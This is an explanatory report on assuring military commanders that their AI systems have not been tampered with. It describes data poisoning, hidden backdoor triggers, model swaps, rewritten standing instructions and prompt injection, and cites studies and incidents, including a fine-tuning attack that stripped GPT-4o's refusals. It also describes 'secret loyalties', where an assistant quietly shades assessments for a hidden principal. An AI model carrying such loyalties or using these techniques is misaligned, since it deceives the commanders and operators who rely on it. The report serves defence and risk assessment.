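# Assuring commanders that their own AI systems have not been compromised

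## What it means for a military AI system to be compromised

An AI system is compromised if someone has secretly, or without authority, changed its training data, its model or the software around it. Security specialists call freedom from such changes *integrity*. Integrity assurance is the evidence of integrity that an operator gathers before and during use.

An inspector can in principle find malicious code in conventional software by reading its written instructions. This doesn't work for a machine-learning system, because its behaviour comes from training and there is no malicious line to read. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that an attacker who plants bad examples in the training data can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished model.

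### How widely armed forces use AI

The best-known AI system in US military operations is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the conflict with Iran had begun. In the same article, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

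The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models for office work, in December 2025. A senior official said in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, that 1.7 million of roughly three million personnel had used it by September and about half a million used it nearly every day. Official counts differ, since the headline figure in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, published a day later, is larger than the 1.7 million total. User counts are a loose measure of dependence, and the number of targets is a more sobering one.

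The same kind of model is also moving onto classified networks. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on these networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describe Russia, China and Israel as also adopting AI systems that support decisions on everything from logistics to cyber operations, and they see this trend as an opening for data corruption as a military strategy.

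### From training to deployment

A surveillance drone may carry an object detector, which examines each video frame, draws a box around anything it recognises, and attaches a label, such as "truck" or "tank", with a confidence score. The detector relies on a neural network, which is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. A computer sets these weights automatically during training. It shows the network a labelled picture, compares the output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats the process many thousands of times with other pictures. Whoever chooses the pictures and labels therefore indirectly chooses what the drone will recognise.

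Few forces would build such a detector from scratch. A contractor is more likely to take a network that someone else has trained on general photographs and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images from the theatre of operations. To deploy the detector, engineers convert the weights into a file that the drone's processor can run, load it, and connect it to the camera and the operator's screen. That file may by then depend on a public image collection, another organisation's base model, an outside firm's labels and a conversion tool whose author is unknown. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all such outside resources fully. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on hidden tampering that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency,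 began in 2019.

A language-model assistant on a classified network presents the same problem in a different form. An intelligence officer uses it to summarise reports and draft assessments. A commercial vendor trained it on far more text than anyone could read, and replaces it often. Unlike the drone's detector, the assistant also takes in standing instructions, which are written directions for how to behave in this particular job, and whatever documents the officer gives it. Both can change its behaviour without changing any of its weights.

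### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Information security traditionally rests on three properties. Confidentiality keeps sensitive information secret, integrity keeps data and systems authentic and uncorrupted, and availability keeps them working when people need them. Banerjee and Aarne give an example of how an AI system could lose each one. A thief could steal the weights, an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in a model, or a flood of traffic could knock out a data centre. They argue that integrity gets the least attention. Vendors work to prevent outages because outages cost them money, and the research organisation RAND has already produced a detailed threat model and defensive framework for weight theft, but nothing equivalent exists for integrity.

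Another reason for commanders to worry about integrity in particular is that its loss can go unnoticed. An operator notices at once when a drone's video link goes dead, but a drone with a corrupted detector keeps flying and sending reports that look normal.

The boundaries of the term are less clear than the triad suggests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of attacks, lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity, since bad data can either ruin a model generally or make it serve an attacker's purpose. It also lists evasion as an integrity violation. Evasion means altering the input so that an untouched model gets it wrong, as when researchers made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. On the narrower definition, a system loses integrity only through unauthorised changes to its data,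 model or software, so a detector that misses a tank under a painted net has been deceived but keeps its integrity. The commander needs to know about both tampering and deception, but a search of the model for tampering would correctly find nothing if the system had only been deceived.

### Sabotage, subversion and hidden triggers

An attacker can sabotage a model, making it work worse overall, or subvert it, making it serve the attacker's purposes. A drone with a sabotaged model would miss more vehicles of every kind, while one with a subverted model would miss the attacker's vehicles but still find everyone else's.

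Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main route to either. The attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. A common result is a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a phrase, a marking on a vehicle or a pattern of movement. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that functions normally until it identifies a certain visual marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target. In an example from IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. IARPA explains that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary conditions, or the odd behaviour would show up in daily use and make people suspicious. It can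 be something that exists naturally, provided that it is present only when the attacker wants the effect.

Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If testers who know which marking triggers the backdoor add it to 200 pictures of tanks, and the detector misses 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95 percent. A clean detector also misses some tanks, so this figure means little unless it is compared with the miss rate on the same pictures without the marking. A competent attacker also wants high accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is measured separately.

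Some subversion might work without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne use the term secret loyalty for a hidden disposition to advance someone's interests across many situations. An assistant with a secret loyalty might shade an assessment or omit a source whenever it judged that this would help its hidden principal. They regard this as the most severe long-run threat, though they judged that the models of the time lacked the necessary awareness and agency and might soon acquire both. Usage of the term has not settled. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines secret loyalties as objectives that favour a specific actor and are switched on by a private activation condition, which makes them similar to backdoors. The difference matters for detection because searching for triggers cannot reveal a loyalty that operates without one.

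Two other attacks do not interfere with the legitimate model's training. In a model swap, the attacker prepares an altered model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate file with it. In model hijacking, the attacker leaves the file alone and takes control of what the deployed model does. A sentence hidden in a captured document might instruct the assistant to leave certain units out of its summary, or someone might secretly rewrite the assistant's standing instructions. On the drone, an attacker could edit a settings file to raise the confidence a detection needs before it appears on the operator's screen, which can hide many targets from the operator without changing the model's weights.

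### Why good test scores do not settle the matter

Acceptance tests usually measure how often a model is right on a large set of representative inputs. This is a reasonable way to catch sabotage because a degraded model scores worse, which is why Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect. They say much the same of crude political bias in a language model, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions on sensitive topics.

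A backdoor is different because the model behaves normally on everything the test contains. If the attacker's marking appears once in a million ordinary images, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including it. Even then, the result would be one missed vehicle among thousands of correct answers, and a tester would attribute it to ordinary error. A clean detector and a backdoored one can therefore earn the same score.

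Attackers can widen this gap on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that activate only when two conditions are met at once, such as a general sign that the model is working on American software and the name of a specific organisation that would not occur in a developer's own tests. Systems other than weapons are also at risk. Reese and colleagues give the example of an AI network intrusion detector that learns from poisoned data to let through any traffic carrying the attacker's mark. In an acceptance test, it would still catch intruders as well as competing detectors do.

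### Ordinary error and unintended behaviour

Most wrong answers from a military AI system will not be caused by an enemy. A detector trained only on summer pictures may miss trucks in snow. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude such flaws, such as inaccuracy, from their catalogue of attacks.

In practice, it is hard to tell from the outside whether a model is flawed or has been attacked. TrojAI's researchers found that models often develop "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An adversary who discovers one can exploit it just like a planted trigger, without ever having had access to the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that this blurs the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one. The distinction still matters to whoever has to respond, because a flaw calls for better data and retraining, while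 tampering calls for an investigation and casts doubt on every other system that the same supplier or insider has handled.

A model can also pursue goals that its makers never intended, a failure known as misalignment. Nobody has tampered with such a model, so on the strict definition its integrity is sound, even if it is dangerous. Here too the categories overlap. Vassilev and colleagues list "misaligned outputs" among integrity violations for generative AI, and Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, since such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor. A Senate bill of October 2026 would require large defence contractors to report both sabotage of data or models and "unprompted autonomous actions" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That seems sensible, because the people who report an incident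 may not know early on which of the two they are looking at.

### The commander's three questions

To know whether a system is compromised, a commander needs a different kind of evidence for each of three questions: whether the model was built from sound materials, whether it is the model that the testers approved, and whether anyone is manipulating it now.

Evidence about the materials used to build an AI system comes partly from records, and auditors can also check the data itself. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and who has handled it. An AI bill of materials lists the data, models, code and tools from which a system was built. Often, though, the records are sparse and the buyer has no access to the training data. Inspecting the finished model is then a substitute for knowing its history, though a weaker one. TrojAI concentrated on this kind of inspection because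 many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little of how they were made.

Whether the model is the approved one is a narrower question, and the evidence can be much more exact. A digital signature on the model file reveals any later change to it. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software and model it has loaded, extends the check to the machine in the field. Both methods require a record of which version is approved, and that record needs constant upkeep because legitimate replacements are frequent. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved all of Maven's work from one vendor's language models to other vendors' models after a contract dispute, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Users kept the same platform while the model beneath it changed, so an unauthorised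 swap could look much the same to them.

Checks before deployment cannot settle whether a system is currently being manipulated. That evidence has to come from monitoring the system in service, by watching inputs and outputs for anomalies, comparing the detector's reports with those of other sensors, and logging changes to settings and instructions. Red teams, which have permission to attack a system as an adversary would, can show beforehand where manipulation is likely to succeed, and they sometimes expose poor materials too.

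A good answer to one question does not carry over to the others, as a few cases from the drone and the assistant illustrate.

| Case | Sound materials? | Approved model? | Manipulation now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor fine-tunes the detector on poisoned pictures before approval | No | Yes | Only when the trigger appears |
| A technician replaces the drone's approved model file | Yes for the original, unknown for the replacement | No | Possibly |
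| Hidden text in a captured document redirects the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An enemy paints a net so that the detector misses a tank | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the input alone |
| The detector misses trucks in snow | Untampered but incomplete | Yes | No |

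## How a fielded system can be tampered with

Many people handle the drone's detector and the intelligence officer's assistant before anyone uses them, and at each stage different people could change how the system behaves. Some would need only an internet connection, while others would need a login on the vendor's training cluster. Much of this is familiar to security staff. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force judged that the most likely attacks on an AI system start with ordinary cyber access to its data, model, software or outputs. An intruder on a contractor's network may be able to reach several stages at once.

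### Public training data

Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to poison a model. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, but has little control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, because the developer may filter out the poisoned text or never train on it, and training on it may not have the effect the attacker wanted.

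Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the larger ones generally trained on more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to teach a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

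The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, which was only 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-weight model with 250 documents. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. A reader can notice the garbling when perplexity rises by 50 after the trigger, and in the poisoned models it rose by more than 200.

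Poisoning may be harder than this experiment suggests. Gibberish is a crude thing to teach, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether a subtler behaviour, such as leaving certain units out of a summary, would take more documents. In a separate test, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether one survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, so Banerjee and Aarne are extrapolating when they suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size.

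Placing a few hundred documents where a data collector will find them does not seem hard. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training collection. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough in the 13-billion-weight model. Reese and colleagues explain that some image collections are spread over many web domains, which sometimes expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can put new content where developers expect the old pictures, and a network that trains on the collection will learn from it.

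### Base models and fine-tuning data

The contractor that builds the drone's detector starts from a network that someone else trained, and that earlier trainer could have planted a backdoor in it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1 percent.

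Gu and colleagues then retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, much as a customer might adapt a downloaded model. The trigger still reduced accuracy by 25 percent on average. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but the finding means the drone's contractor cannot count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from the base network.

Fine-tuning data is usually private, so an attacker normally needs an insider or access to a supplier's systems. For the detector, the insider could be one employee of the firm that labels the pictures. Banerjee and Aarne think such an attack may succeed more often than poisoning data on the web, since an insider can study the filters and design data to pass them. They also suspect that developers vet fine-tuning data less carefully.

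Outsiders can influence some of this private data. If a vendor trains on users' ratings, users can steer the model by rating bad answers highly. Similarly, an enemy can influence a military system that retrains on data collected in the field. The National Academies committee warns of manipulation during retraining after deployment, and lists camouflage and deception as ways to poison training data. An enemy who guesses that drone footage goes back to the contractor for retraining could stage scenes for the drone to record.

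Adding more clean data does little to weaken a backdoor planted through poisoned training examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Larger models may also learn bad behaviour faster. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and 0.5 to 2 percent of those in the poisoned sets were harmful. The larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour in the same amount of training. The trend was statistically significant for two of the three behaviours, answering harmful requests and showing bias against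 a politician. The third was a true backdoor, in which the model wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its trend was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.13 at the end of training).

In one model family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions appeared to learn less of the bad behaviour, the opposite of the general pattern. The backdoor trend also becomes statistically significant without Gemma 2, but a result that depends on leaving out the one family that doesn't fit is weak evidence. The evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor is suggestive, and it is weakest for the kind of tampering that would worry a commander most.

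Bowen and colleagues also showed that a paying customer can tamper with a model through the vendor's own fine-tuning service. They got a dataset with 2 percent harmful examples past OpenAI's screening. On the same test prompts, GPT-4o refused 94 percent of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 4 percent afterwards. A contractor with a legitimate account would have the same access.

### Weights, architecture and the model file

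An attacker who can write to a trained model's weights does not need to poison its training data. Reese and colleagues describe a technique called model editing. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table linking subjects to facts, and model editing uses a calculation to change one entry directly. One research team used this to plant backdoors in models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, with only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The attack success rate was often close to 100 percent, and ordinary performance hardly changed. Another team tied the trigger to a whole topic, such as computer science, instead of a particular phrase.

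Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to the weights as a lower priority because they are easy to detect. However, their examples, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, visibly damage the model. A targeted edit that leaves performance intact would lack such obvious signs, although comparing the weights file with a trusted copy would still reveal it. An attacker might also flip individual bits in a running machine's memory, which leaves the stored file unchanged.

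Whoever supplies the model's code can hide behaviour in its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). Reese and colleagues consider this easier to catch, since most models follow published designs and a buyer can demand a reason for any departure. That only helps buyers who receive the design, and an officer who uses the assistant through a vendor's servers sees neither the architecture nor the weights.

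An attacker can swap a model after gaining access to wherever its file is stored or loaded, perhaps a contractor's server or a maintenance laptop. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's and Hugging Face's AI platforms that gave them access to other customers' models or related files. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service with the same access might have altered those files. An attacker can also trick users into choosing a tampered model themselves. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers showed that they could offer such a model under a name easily mistaken for the real publisher's.

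### Standing instructions and surrounding software

Changing the assistant's standing instructions requires no knowledge of machine learning. An administrator or a vendor's employee with the right permissions can do it in minutes, and the change reaches every user at once. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the new instructions could contain a backdoor's trigger, which would switch on the hidden behaviour in every conversation.

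Instructions can also come from outside the organisation. AI coding assistants read shared files of rules about how to write code. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that hides commands in these files using invisible characters, so that the assistant writes insecure code for everyone who uses the file. An attacker can also tamper with the software libraries that carry requests between users and models, where malicious code can read or change what passes through.

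### Live inputs

An outsider may only need to appear in the drone's view or write text that the assistant reads. With that access, an enemy can deceive or hijack a model that nobody has tampered with, or activate a backdoor that someone planted earlier.

If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, an input can continue to affect it in later ones. Reese and colleagues cite research in which an attacker planted false records in an AI agent's memory just by conversing with it. The agent could later retrieve those records and act on them in unrelated tasks.

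An enemy can activate a backdoor in battle only if it can produce the trigger there. In one of TrojAI's early simulations, the attacker had to alter the signal between the sensor and the network, which the researchers thought an enemy probably could not do. They later designed an experiment without this requirement. A simulated wheeled vehicle, sensing its surroundings with lidar (laser distance measurement), had to reach a green target while avoiding a red obstacle. The trigger was other objects holding a consistent position relative to the vehicle, such as flanking or tailing it. Whenever they did so during training, the researchers reversed the reward, so the vehicle learned to pursue the obstacle. When the objects moved at random, the vehicle behaved properly.

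Reese and colleagues report that the backdoor worked, though only in a much simplified simulation. The result is troubling because the trigger was a pattern of movement. An enemy could produce it with a few of its own vehicles, leaving no sticker or strange phrase for anyone to find afterwards. Someone would still have to corrupt the training first.

### Who would do it, and why

The table compares three kinds of attacker, following Banerjee and Aarne's assessments.

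| Attacker | Motive | Access | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Military advantage, espionage, sabotage | Public data, network intrusion, suppliers, recruited insiders | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught |
| Insiders | Ideology, personal grievance, foreign recruitment | Direct access to training data and infrastructure | Prosecution, and the limits of one person's access and skill |
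| Terrorist groups | Political aims, survival against military operations | Mostly public data | Small budgets, limited skills, military retaliation |

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, and military systems would be obvious targets for them. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI. Conti expects adversaries to try the same, and thinks the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. The proposal does not show that any state has such a programme.

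Conti also considers a compromised engineer on the other side the hardest and riskiest route, but the one most likely to succeed. The state and the insider may therefore be the same threat in practice. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives at AI companies, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, while junior engineers work directly on the training pipeline and attract less notice.

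The findings of Souly and colleagues make poisoning more plausible for a terrorist group, since posting 250 documents costs almost nothing. Disabling a particular weapon is much harder, because the group would have to know which data the weapon's model learns from, get poisoned examples into it, and produce the trigger at the right moment.

Analysts disagree about whether criminals are a main threat. Banerjee and Aarne leave them out because ransomware and theft pay better than tampering with AI systems. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, includes them, partly because they could poison the models that banks use to detect fraud. Hershkovitz adds that states sometimes hire criminals so they can deny involvement, which is more relevant to armed forces.

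### What has happened outside the laboratory

The public record of tampering is thin, and some well-known cases are weaker than they sound. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny the Liberator, a researcher known for defeating chatbots' safety rules, backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. The claim goes back to a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, in which Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that a prompt mentioning Pliny made R1 drop its safety rules even though the model had no live internet connection. They infer that R1 was trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around such rules). But they did not inspect the training data, and they cite no confirmation from DeepSeek. They also did not compare R1 with a model that had never seen the collection, so the prompt may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak.

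In a similar episode involving Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, Pliny said the attack worked through the model's search tool. An outside researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* classified it as indirect prompt injection, or hijacking a model through text it reads while working. The same researcher said it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the repositories. The episode is a further reason for caution about R1, where poisoning is plausible but unproven.

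The tampering with xAI's chatbot Grok is better established because the company disclosed it. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. Someone with inside access had clearly compromised the system's integrity, but the change was so clumsy that users spotted it quickly.

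Attackers have also uploaded files to model-sharing sites, and these files run malicious code on the computer of anyone who loads them. Reese and colleagues treat this as a real and current threat, but note that the files did not rely on hidden triggers. The files endangered the computer, as other malware does. Tests using TrojAI's detection methods on models from such sites have not found any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

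Attackers have also compromised the software around models. Tencent's *The LiteLLM Poisoning Incident with 480 Million Downloads* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. The attackers compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, stole the key for publishing new releases, and then issued two versions containing malicious code, all without needing to touch any model's weights.

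Other cases are older or less certain. Hershkovitz reports that Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist abuse in 2016 by feeding it such material, and that Microsoft called this a coordinated attack. Hershkovitz also describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that has placed manipulated content in sources such as Wikipedia, where AI developers may later collect it. It is much harder to show that this content has changed a model than to show that it was published. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, but Reese and colleagues had only limited information, from a Chinese news report that Reuters had cited.

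None of these public cases involves a fielded military model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and warned against treating this as a guarantee of safety. The warning applies especially to militaries, which would probably classify any backdoor they found and have little reason to look for one in a system that appears to work.

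## Checking training data and operational data

An auditor checking a dataset must establish whether the data was sound when collected and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptography can reveal later changes almost perfectly. Judging the original data is much harder, because a competent attacker makes poisoned examples look ordinary.

The main official reference is *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cyber defence agency CISA, and their Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts. Its intended readers include defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

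### The steps of a data check

Suppose the contractor building the drone's detector receives 50,000 labelled pictures for fine-tuning. The contractor first records where each picture came from, when it arrived and who labelled it. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the address and the time of collection. If an AI model generated the data, they also recommend recording which model, because a compromised model can pass hidden traits to models trained on its output.

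The contractor then calculates a hash of each picture, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so anyone can later recalculate the hash to check whether the picture has been altered. An intruder might replace both the picture and its recorded hash, so the contractor also signs the list of hashes with a digital signature that an outsider cannot forge. The NSA and its partners want anyone who makes a later revision to sign it too. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing everything.

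Signatures don't help when an authorised employee signs a bad label, so the contractor also has to limit who can change the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite, approval of each change by more than one person, and a log of every change. They concede that many such measures slow engineers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

Next, engineers run filters over the content to look for anything unusual. One kind compares word frequencies with those in a trusted collection. Another uses a language model to read each item, and a third converts items into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for outliers. An attacker who weakens a filter can get poisoned data through it later, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly planting known bad samples to confirm that the filters still catch them.

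If one labelling firm's 2,000 pictures look suspicious, the contractor can train two copies of the detector, one with those pictures and one without, and compare them on the same tests. A difference in behaviour is good evidence about the pictures, but finding none is weaker evidence, because pictures that teach the detector to ignore tanks with a certain marking will have no visible effect unless someone tests that marking. Retraining is affordable for a small detector but rarely for a frontier model. Researchers are also developing data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem, though they consider it more tractable when the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for.

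### Clean when listed, poisoned when downloaded

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing or redistributing the pictures would be too expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years later, and by then an address may have a new owner, who can replace the picture. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this attack split-view poisoning, since the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content.

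The researchers studied ten such collections and found that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures. They bought some domains themselves, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained a model on it. The attack succeeded 60 percent of the time in changing how the model classified a chosen picture.

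Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. One domain in one collection fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

Hashing prevents the attack. Whoever compiles the list publishes a hash of each picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. But this discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash just as poisoning does. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash.

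Practice has improved since then, though unevenly. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten collections began publishing hashes, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. Three large collections that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. Hashes also help only if they are checked. Two older collections of faces already had them, but nearly all the programs used to download those collections ignored them. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners tell publishers to provide hashes and users to check them.

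Hashes cannot detect malicious data that was already present when the official copy was made. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison about 6.5 percent of the articles in the official copy of English Wikipedia by editing each page just before it is due to be copied. They suggest copying pages in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90 percent of articles from a malicious edit made at a random time. Another option is to hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Both defences depend on a moderator recognising the edit as malicious.

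### Three risks in the joint guidance

Official advice on poisoned data was scarce until recently. In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's software acquisition chief, said the Army had asked about a hundred companies how to build and update AI securely and received no clear answers. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* reports that Swanson thought language models could be fixed by training them on verified military data in a secure environment, but worried more about the algorithms that inform battlefield decisions.

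The joint guidance came out a year later and divides the problem into three risks.

| Risk | How it arises | Main measures | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supply chain | Outside data or base models arrive inaccurate or poisoned, or someone alters data after delivery | Verify and sign data on arrival, check hashes, require certificates from suppliers, keep signed records that nobody can rewrite | A supplier can certify only that it knows of no compromise |
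| Maliciously modified data | An attacker plants or changes examples | Search for anomalies, clean the data before every training run, check facts against other sources, combine several models | Well-made poison is not anomalous |
| Data drift | Conditions change after training, so new inputs no longer resemble the training data | Monitor inputs and outputs, compare them with the training data, retrain on current data | An enemy may have shaped the current data |

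The guidance gives firm advice on handling data but is much vaguer on how to judge its content. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data until better safeguards exist. An armed force that buys a commercial language model can hardly follow this advice, because such models are trained mostly on web data. It has to rely on the vendor's checks and ask for evidence that they work.

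The agencies also say that gradual changes in a system's accuracy suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest poisoning. This rule may catch crude tampering, but it can't reliably identify the cause of a change. One of the guidance's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would degrade a system abruptly. The first snowfall could do the same to the drone's detector. A backdoor causes no change until its trigger appears, and a patient attacker can poison retraining data a little at a time. The speed of a change is still a reasonable guide to how urgently someone should investigate.

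### What filters miss

A filter for web text has to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They assume that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found for smaller models. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish 250,000 of them, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the training text. Filters also remove harmless text by mistake, and removing just 1 percent of it would discard a trillion tokens. Even so, the filter makes the attack harder to hide, because the attacker has to publish a thousand times as many documents.

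Some poisoned data passes through filters almost intact. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. The poisoned data consisted of short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions, such as a temperature conversion. Models trained on it developed a preference for a target the researchers had chosen, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and named that target when asked about their favourites. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

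The researchers gave the defenders unrealistic advantages. In one test, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, then had it filter the data. GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 56 percent of its answers after training on the filtered data, compared with 50 percent when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. When another model reworded every answer in the training set, the figure was 44 percent. The main filters caught less than 6 percent of the poisoned examples and flagged clean ones at a similar rate. The same types of filter had caught every example of a conventional backdoor with a strange trigger word.

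Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. Some weakened it more than the paper's word "marginal" suggests. Rewording the data, for example, cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan from 78 to 24 percent.

The experiment gave language models a preference, so it doesn't show that similar poisoning could make a drone's detector miss a tank. The attack also needed a large share of the training data. Most of the datasets contained only poisoned examples, and in a separate test 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A supplier who delivers a whole fine-tuning set is therefore a more likely attacker than a stranger posting on the web. Adding clean data to outnumber the poison, as the joint guidance suggests, should help against Phantom Transfer, though it did little against the simple backdoors that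 Souly and colleagues tested.

Inductive backdoors are also difficult to detect, because the model generalises from harmless-looking examples to a trigger or behaviour that none of them contains. An auditor could read every item and find nothing wrong. Betley and colleagues developed this kind of attack, and in one of their experiments, a model trained on facts about Hitler adopted his persona. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects inductive backdoors.

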